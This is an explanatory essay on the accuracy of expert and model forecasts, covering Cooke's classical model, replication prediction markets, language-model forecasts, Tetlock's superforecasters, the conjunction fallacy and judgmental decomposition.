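The classical model is a widely used procedure that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. It goes back to a 1988 paper by Roger Cooke and colleagues. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method and evaluates it on 33 studies.

The experts answer about ten test questions from their field in addition to the client's questions. They don't know the answers to the test questions when they respond, but the researchers do or soon will. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.

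These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least this far from those shares. If N is the number of test questions, sᵢ the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ the share that should have, we compute

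2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and look up the result in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two engineers, Ada and Ben, answer ten test questions about power plants. One true value falls below Ada's 90% range, one falls above it, and the other eight fall inside it, four below her median and four above. The formula gives 0.89. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large 83% of the time, so Ada's score is 0.83. Ben is more overconfident, with two true values below his range, two above it, and three on each side of his median within it. The formula gives 6.2, which corresponds to a score of only 0.10.

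The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over a background range, which covers everyone's answers and the truth, plus a margin of 10% at each end. Say one question is how many hours a plant was shut down last year. Ada answers 10, 40 and 70, Ben answers 90, 100 and 110, and the truth is 65, so the background range runs from 0 to 120. Ada's intervals cover 8%, 25%, 25% and 42% of it, and the information in Ada's answer is

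0.05 ln(0.05/0.08) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.42) = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 1.36 for Ben, whose range is a third as wide. The information score is the average over all test questions, but we assume this question is typical. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
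| Information score | 0.40 | 1.36 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Weight | 71% | 29% |

If Ada then gives a 30% chance of a long shutdown next year and Ben gives 5%, the weighted answer is 0.71 × 30% + 0.29 × 5% = 23%. Equal weights would give 17.5%.

An expert whose ranges usually miss the true value gets little weight, however narrow the ranges are. If six of the ten true values had fallen outside Ben's ranges, three above and three below, Ben would have had a calibration score of 0.002 and a weight of less than 1%. The full method also drops experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, which is chosen so that the combined forecast does best on the test questions. In about a dozen of the 33 studies, the weighted panel scored exactly the same as its best member, so that person apparently got all the weight.

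### Weighted and unweighted panels

Most of the experts in these studies were badly calibrated. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third were statistically accurate. Yet when the researchers simply averaged each panel's probabilities, the result failed the usual 5% test of accuracy in only one of the 33 studies. (With about ten questions per study, only fairly bad calibration fails that test.)

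Averaging helps because experts who are each too sure often disagree. If we average Ada's and Ben's probabilities for the hours of shutdown, the 90% range is about 13 to 109, much wider than either engineer's own. Averaging their three values instead gives a range of 50 to 90, which hides the disagreement. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Bamber and colleagues in which panels that averaged values this way failed the 5% test in 18 of the 33 studies.

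Equal weights may produce ranges too wide to be useful. Weighting by performance is meant to narrow them without losing much calibration. Performance-weighted panels had a better combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of the 33 studies, but they were scored on the same questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The performance-weighted panels still did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

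The weighted panels' advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the unweighted panels, but their calibration scores were about a quarter lower. A client who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Some researchers doubt that the weights help. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighted panels did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng extended this test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, but they found none when they extended it to 40.

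Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighted forecasts. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the other nine tosses, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%, although the removed toss was a tail. If we remove a head instead, the forecast for heads falls to 32%. The weighted forecast therefore does worse than the equal-weight forecast on every removed toss.

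Colson and Cooke's test has weaknesses too. It scores panels by the same product that determines the weights, and its 80% split is one of the most favourable to the weighted panels. They chose that split mainly because weights based on fewer questions are unstable, but when they averaged over all split sizes, the weighted panels won in 23 studies instead of 26. Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of older studies avoids the scoring problem by measuring how close the panels' medians were to the truth. The weighted panel was closer in 74% of comparisons.

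### Predicting which studies will replicate

To replicate a study, researchers repeat it with new data and check whether the result holds up. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 published claims and succeeded with 151, or 55%. The attempts were part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. SCORE also collected human and machine predictions of the outcomes.

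Individual scientists have been poor at predicting study results. In 2015 Dreber and colleagues asked 76 psychology professors and graduate students how likely 44 published studies were to replicate. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, calculated that the respondents' average Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They expected 54% of the studies to replicate, but about 32% did.

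These scores are for individuals, and the average of their forecasts would have scored better. Suppose half of a group gives a study a 90% chance of replicating and the other half gives it 30%. If the study doesn't replicate, their average Brier score is (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45, but the group's average forecast of 60% scores 0.36. If it does replicate, the scores are 0.25 and 0.16. The gain is 0.09 either way, which is the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps more when people disagree more, but it can't remove the optimism that the psychologists shared.

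A prediction market is another way to combine opinions. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if a study replicates. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% has a reason to buy at 60 cents, which pushes the price up. Researchers read the final price as the probability that the study will replicate. They ran such markets alongside several replication projects between 2015 and 2018. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon 2021) concludes from forecasting studies of this kind that crowds can predict which findings will replicate.

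SCORE compared a market with structured discussion. The Replication Markets team used surveys and markets. The repliCATS project put people in groups that discussed each claim under a fixed protocol, then combined their estimates with a formula. Together the two teams assessed 3,000 papers. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked both against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%, a difference of about two claims. Both had an AUC of 0.76. (AUC is another name for the C-statistic used to score the surgeons' predictions, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

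Prediction markets don't always do this well. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with the average survey answer. With only 28 replications, the survey result is compatible with no relationship. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that we learn far more from running a replication than from any forecast of it.

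### Machine predictions of replication

Statistical models can also use features of an original study to predict whether it will replicate. In a preregistered test on new studies, the model from *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd et al., 2019) classified 71% correctly, with an AUC of 0.73, similar to the record of the prediction markets.

That success didn't carry over to SCORE. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that none of three automated systems could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The systems were designed to predict human experts' judgments of a claim, and they did this moderately well. Some earlier successes may also have been weaker than they looked. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* re-examines a machine-learning model used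 to estimate replication rates across psychology. The model's training data contained duplicate papers, and its predictions were related to the papers' language style, which doesn't cause a finding to replicate.

The latest tests come from a public competition. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes its first round, in which teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes and could use any automated method, including language models. The table uses each team's best set of predictions, and its last row compares the claims the teams rated most likely to replicate with those they rated least likely.

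| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat answering 50% every time | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Difference in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*. The organizers had released the first round's outcomes before the second began, so teams could train on claims from the same source. This probably helped, although new teams had also joined and the available AI models may have improved. The second-round median is below the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters, but the two figures do not come from the same 37 claims, and the best models did about as well as or better than some earlier efforts.

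The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. Only 46% of them replicated, compared with 55% in the second round, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams' predictions were anchored to the earlier, higher rates. Forty-one claims are too few to be sure, but if this explanation is right, the models had learned a replication rate that didn't apply to the new claims.

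Adding people to these systems may still help. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that markets with both human and artificial traders mostly matched or beat markets with artificial traders alone.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasting the size of an effect is harder than forecasting whether a study will replicate, because an estimate can be wrong by any amount. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested experts' forecasts of effect sizes. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, under 18 conditions that offered different reasons to try hard, such as pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results of three conditions (no extra pay, 1 cent per 100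 points and 10 cents per 100 points), then asked them to predict the results of the other 15.

The average of the experts' forecasts missed by about 5% of the typical score, while individual experts missed by 8%. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, and averaging five experts' forecasts was enough to get much of the improvement in accuracy.

Bowen compared the individual forecasts with a very simple model, which draws lines between the three known results and assumes that workers care only about expected pay. The economists' forecasts had a mean squared error of about 50,000, as did the model when it assumed that workers cared nothing for charity. The model's error was about 35,000 when it assumed that they valued money for charity as much as their own. Neither version's difference from the economists was statistically significant. If averaging reduced squared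 errors in line with the fall from 8% to 5%, the experts' average forecast would have an error of about 20,000 and beat both versions. This conversion is rough, but it shows that the result can depend heavily on whether the model is compared with individual experts or with the average of 200.

The experts' largest error came from a plausible verbal argument. Psychologists have argued that a tiny payment can reduce effort because it crowds out people's own motivation. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) reports that the experts on average expected a payment of 0.1 cents per 100 points to reduce effort by 12%, but workers scored 24% higher with it than with no extra pay. An equation for the costs and benefits of effort, fitted only to the three known results, predicted this condition well.

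Another mechanical method did worse than the experts. DellaVigna and Pope averaged the effects found in 42 earlier papers on similar treatments and used these averages as predictions. The average error of these predictions was more than twice the experts'. Almost none of the papers had studied online workers, and the experts' forecasts seem to have accounted for the new setting better than the averages did.

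Experts are much worse at predicting the effects of nudges, which are small changes meant to influence behaviour without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Bowen compared forecasts in three nudge projects with always predicting no effect. In the third column of the table, I estimate a lower limit for the squared error of the experts' average forecast by squaring their average bias.

| Project | Individual experts | Experts' average, at least | "No effect" |
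|---|---|---|---|
| 53 nudges to visit a gym | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| 22 text messages about flu vaccines | 64 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 126 trials by two US nudge units | 55 | 11 | 7.5 |

Averaging the forecasts could remove most of the error for the text messages, because the experts disagreed so widely, but very little of it for the gym. The gym forecasters, who worked at behavioural science companies, expected the typical nudge to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. In all three projects, even the average forecast would have been less accurate than a rule simple enough for anyone to write down in a few seconds.

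Predicting which of two policies will work better is easier than predicting the size of their effects, because overestimating both effects equally doesn't change which is larger. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, 863 academic experts forecast the effects of policies that researchers had tested in experiments. Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, and the average forecast of 30 experts was correct 86% of the time.

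DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but it was too high overall. A formula could correct these human judgments by shrinking every forecast towards zero by a fixed proportion, estimated from past errors.

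### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now make many of these predictions. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They prompted GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as various Americans would under each condition, and calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy can't have come simply from results in that data. GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, as the human experts did.

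In a second set of 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, the predictions were less accurate but still comparable to those of pooled experts. GPT-4 is far behind the best current models, so language models can probably do better than these results suggest.

A test in neuroscience favoured language models more clearly. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that the models were right 81% of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63% of the time. The neuroscientists were assessed individually, and pooling their answers might have narrowed the gap.

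These results don't fit neatly into a comparison between quantitative models and verbal argument. GPT-4 computes its answers, but nobody wrote equations for how Americans respond to a message, and experts can't inspect its assumptions as they can a fishery model's. The reason to trust it, as with a panel of experts, is its record on experiments with known results.

### Choosing experts by their records

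Credentials predicted accuracy poorly in most of these studies. In the key-pressing experiment, full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and experts who had published on a treatment were no better at predicting its effect. Doctoral students were at least as accurate as the academics. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's larger data set, expertise in a field didn't improve accuracy either, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

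Past accuracy was more useful. DellaVigna and Pope used forecasters' effort, confidence and accuracy on one treatment to predict their accuracy on the others. The students this method ranked in the top fifth were 15% more accurate than the academic experts. The method was worse at distinguishing accurate academics from inaccurate ones. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on the first treatment were about 30 points more accurate on the others, compared with 9 points for the academics.

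In that experiment, the test and the remaining questions concerned the same task and the same kind of workers. When the classical model is used, the questions of interest often differ more from the test questions. Clients usually ask about quantities that nobody will observe for years, if ever, so Colson and Cooke could check the weights only on other test questions. Ada's good answers about last year's shutdowns are decent evidence that she will answer well about next year's, but weaker evidence that she can estimate the chance of a meltdown, which may depend on causes that no ordinary shutdown involves. Similarly, experts on AI could answer test questions about next year's benchmark scores, but a good record on those would be only weak evidence that their probabilities of an AI catastrophe are accurate.

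## What reasoning in words does to a forecast

Experts estimating the chance of a meltdown will probably imagine how one might happen. For example, a pump fails, the backup pump fails too, and a tired operator misreads a gauge. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

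### Stories, explanations and vague words

In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The second probability should be lower, because it leaves out every suspension without an invasion, but the second group's estimates were more than three times as high.

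| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, and those in the last row come from students.

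Each person in this experiment saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a suspension that the others had overlooked. If so, the others' estimate was too low because they hadn't thought of that route, not because they made a logical error. Either way, the estimates depended heavily on whether the question suggested a story.

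People also make the mistake when they can compare the two statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age condition applied to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent error. The causal link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to account for about half the errors.

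Explanations have a similar effect. Other students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. The students were given the explanation, so the experiment can't show how strongly experts are swayed by explanations they think of themselves. But Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to raise the estimate when the motive is reasonable and not obvious, and people consult experts to hear explanations of that kind.

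Vague words such as "might happen" make these errors harder to correct. Tetlock and colleagues point out that if the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can still say that it almost did, or that it eventually will.

Vagueness can also mislead the person who relies on the forecast. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their report to President Kennedy, they described this as "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

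### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock asked experts for numerical forecasts, compared them with what happened, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins, in a text also titled *Expert Political judgment*, says the project ran for almost 20 years and had experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes of each question. For example, economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. According to a library's review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism made 82,361 predictions. Other accounts say about 28,000, probably because they count the three estimates for each question as one prediction.

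The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock explains in the interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance also happened.

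More reasoning can make a forecast less accurate than a simple rule. Suppose incumbents win 80% of elections. Someone who always predicts that the incumbent will win will be right 80% of the time. A pundit who picks the challenger in a fifth of elections, for reasons that have no bearing on who wins, will be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

More sophisticated statistical models did much better than the experts. According to the book's comparison, quoted on the blog Rolling Alpha, the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while the models explained 47% on average. These models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) asks how anyone could build such a model for an event like the end of apartheid, as opposed to inflation. The doubt is reasonable,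 and the models' advantage may be limited to quantities that governments regularly measure.

The experts' style of reasoning affected their accuracy, while their politics and professional backgrounds made little difference. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In the blog Slate Star Codex's summary, hedgehogs did worse than chance and foxes did a little better than chance. The conjunction fallacy may be part of the reason, because an outcome seems more likely when it comes with a plausible cause, and a hedgehog's theory provides one for whatever it predicts. A fox who knows several theories will more often think of a cause for the opposite outcome too.

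### The case for verbal reasoning

Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, is the best evidence that people can forecast well without formal models. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers predicted events for the project, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project beat four other university-based teams in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament.

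Each year the project labelled the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". In the data that Friedman and colleagues analysed, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.093, compared with 0.153 for all forecasters and 0.189 for untrained people working alone. In the slides for *How much better can we get*, Tetlock reports that teams of superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead as well as regular forecasters predicted them 150 days ahead. Superforecasters generally kept their lead in later years, so it can't be mainly luck.

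Friedman and colleagues describe superforecasters as people who approached each question flexibly and drew on many kinds of information rather than one theory or method, which makes them sound like Tetlock's foxes. Formal models were rare even among forecasters whose training recommended them. In the fourth year, trained forecasters who worked alone could mark which principles they had used. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), they marked a mathematical or statistical model in only 453 of 6,714 explanations (7%), and the preferences of powerful people more than three times as often.

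Lack of time may be one reason superforecasters don't build more models. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay about tournaments, argues that few people can spend ten hours on a question when they have 30 or more to answer. Superforecasters might build more models if they had a month for each question.

A formula also helped the project win. It combined many people's probabilities into one forecast, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%.

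### What an hour of training added

The project randomly chose who received its training, which took less than an hour. The table shows Brier scores for people who worked alone, on the scale that runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
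| 3, expanded | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, expanded | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Probability training taught people to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and to average independent estimates. Scenario training taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. Scenario training helped as much as probability training in the only year when it was tested separately. This is good evidence for careful verbal reasoning, although scenario training also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%.

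Arguing with others helped more than training did. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) later analyzed forecasters who regularly explained their answers. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, they estimate that working in a team improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations and training by 0.09.

Chang and colleagues use Iraq to show how a reference class can keep forecasters from putting too much confidence in a story. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 26 of the world's 194 countries (13%) had such weapons. To raise a probability from 13% to 95%, the evidence has to be about 120 times as likely if the country has the weapons as if it doesn't. Analysts who had done this calculation might have asked whether their evidence was that strong.

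Choosing a reference class is still a verbal judgment. Chang and colleagues get 17% if they count only the Middle East. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the figure would presumably be much higher among countries with that history. The calculation doesn't show which class is right, but it makes the disagreement easy to see.

### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse the explanations people gave for their forecasts. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The software gave higher scores to explanations like the second, which compare the case with past ones.

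It also measured whether people weighed opposing views (what the researchers call "howevers") or piled up reasons on one side ("moreovers").

Making comparisons with past cases correlated with accuracy at 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project and 0.18 among 485 paid forecasters in a 2019 tournament. Weighing opposing views correlated with accuracy at 0.28 and 0.20, respectively. Listing many reasons had a weaker correlation, 0.11 in the 2019 tournament. More accurate forecasters also wrote less about the future and more about the past.

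None of these correlations is large, and even 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. Superforecasters also wrote longer explanations and worked in trained teams, so it is hard to tell how much the habits helped. But the project assigned training and teamwork at random, and these increased the two habits as well as accuracy, as we would expect if the habits are useful.

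### How much precision is worth

Many foreign policy analysts think world politics is too complex for precise probabilities. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. Seven bins correspond to a list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much the score worsened on the median question.

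| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero. If one of them gives a 4% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the forecast scores 0.0016. Rounded to the middle of the lowest of three bins, the forecast becomes 16.7% and scores 0.028, which is 17 times as high but only 0.026 more.

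Ordinary forecasters lose very little accuracy when they use seven well-defined phrases instead of numbers. Intelligence analysts can do well with such phrases too. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted phrases such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports, and found the forecasts very well calibrated, if somewhat underconfident. But the other 44% of the 3,622 forecasts in the reports could not be converted this way.

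Readers probably lose more when forecasts are given in words than these results suggest. Rounding assumes that everyone knows which bin a phrase refers to, but Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs put "a fair chance" on opposite sides of 50%.

### People against models and hybrids

The US intelligence community later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and models could do better together. Its questions covered subjects such as interest rates, oil prices and killings by Boko Haram. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) describes the first trial. The models extended past data automatically, and the rules barred experts from tuning them by hand. Only about a third of the questions had usable data. The table covers the questions with a model forecast, again on the doubled scale.

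| Information available | Volunteers | Paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Chart of past data | 0.23 | – |
| Chart and model forecast | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The model alone scored 0.39, which matched the paid workers but was worse than the volunteers. The model did better than people at predicting killings by Boko Haram and hacking incidents, but worse on oil production, food prices and financial data.

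Volunteers who saw the model's forecasts did worst of the three volunteer groups, but they also did worst on questions without a model forecast, so they were probably just less accurate forecasters. After adjusting for the type of forecaster and the difficulty of the question, Beger and Ward estimate that charts slightly improved accuracy and model forecasts slightly reduced it.

The second trial, in 2019, was a better test of whether people forecast more accurately when they have a model. For *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 547 paid workers to see past data alone, data with a model's forecast, or data with models they could adjust. Teams in the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, by contrast, chose their own methods.

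Seeing the model's forecast improved the median score by 0.04 standard deviations compared with seeing data alone, but it improved the mean by only 0.01, so some of the worst forecasts must have become worse. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that seeing the model helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Letting people adjust the models added little, and they rarely did so. None of the participants were superforecasters or experts, who might know better when to ignore a model.

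The best combination of people and models scored 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the best combination from a separate group without models. IARPA, the agency behind the competition, reports this as a 10% gain in accuracy. But Benjamin and colleagues calculate that their formula for combining people's forecasts would have produced about 31% of the gain without any models. Adding their own forecasters, some of whom had seen the models, brought this to 97%. Including the models' forecasts in the final combination contributed the remaining 3%.

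On the 153 questions with suitable data, the two main models beat the average human forecast and did slightly worse than the best combination of human forecasts. Their scores correlated only 0.3 with that combination's scores, so models and people often did badly on different questions, and combining their forecasts can therefore help even when neither is clearly better.

### What makes verbal reasoning accurate

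The best forecasters reason mostly in words, but much of their accuracy seems to come from a few simple uses of numbers. If North Korea had launched medium-range missiles in three of the last ten comparable periods, a forecaster who started at 30% would be using a very simple quantitative model. The forecaster would then use verbal argument for a limited purpose, such as deciding whether current negotiations justify lowering the figure to 20%. Because the figure is explicit, others can challenge the adjustment and later score it.

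Forecasters who revised their numbers more often, and so made more forecasts per question, were also more accurate in each of the project's first three years, although Chang and colleagues found no significant relationship in the fourth. Scoring seems to have helped mainly by letting the project identify the superforecasters and give their forecasts more weight. Forecasters with a year's experience could see their scores and rankings, yet they were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

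A formal model can still do some of this work better. If the chance of a launch is 20% over 100 days and every day is equally risky, the forecast should fall to about 11% after 50 days without a launch. A formula will make that adjustment every day, which a person may forget to do. Models also help when there are too few people to answer all the questions. In simulations by Benjamin and colleagues, including models protected the combined forecast as the number of human forecasters fell. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of systems that combine human and model forecasts, finds that models succeed where structured data are plentiful and do worse where data are sparse.

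Most of the evidence for good verbal reasoning comes from forecasts about the near future. The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues analysed were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Someone forecasting an unprecedented event decades away can still state a number and revise it, but has no obvious reference class and may never see the forecast scored.

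## Splitting a question into steps and multiplying

A forecaster with no reference class can still split a question into parts, estimate each part and combine the estimates by arithmetic. Researchers call this decomposition. It produces a small quantitative model whose inputs are usually guesses.

If asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, most people would have no idea, but they could start from a population of 200 million and families of four, which makes 50 million families. If 60% of families own a camera and 30% of those own a Polaroid, then 9 million families own a Polaroid. If each uses six packs a year, nine-tenths of them colour, the total is about 49 million colour packs. The true figure was 51 million.

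The question comes from Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon's *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975). They gave 151 students up to five such problems and had about half of the students answer in steps. Answering in steps was less accurate in only one of 13 comparisons. For the amount of tobacco grown in the United States, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers in steps. The steps made almost no difference for the number of American families, which students could estimate well directly.

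The researchers had chosen the steps. In a side test, 11 students who made up their own steps did worse than 11 who were given the researchers' steps, though the difference could be due to chance.

### When the steps make an estimate worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting a question can also make answers less accurate. They randomly assigned 280 people to answer ten questions directly or in steps. The table shows the factor by which a typical answer was off, where 1 is exactly right.

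| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Car accidents per year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
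| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The steps helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, although the gains for trousers and shoes were small enough to be chance. They hurt with three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong think very large numbers confuse people, and that steps help by avoiding them. (The 1975 paper had misprinted the number of postcards that Philadelphia schoolchildren sent in for a contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Later papers repeated the figure without question.)

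The estimates of Argentine immigration got so much worse because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total, and people's errors on the parts weren't independent. When errors go in the same direction, multiplying compounds them. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With six such factors, the product is about three times the true value.

Splitting a question is therefore most promising when the answer is very hard to estimate directly, the parts are easier to estimate, and their errors tend to cancel out. Otherwise, MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a direct estimate.

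### Probabilities are a different task

These experiments concerned quantities that someone could look up. There is much less evidence about multiplying probabilities to forecast whether an event will happen. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research on splitting questions and only a few studies that included a control group forecasting without it. In one of these studies, people extrapolated a series more accurately when they estimated its trend and seasonal pattern separately, which is a quite different task from multiplying the probabilities of six future events. The essay estimates that four forecasters could run a first test of the method in under six hours.

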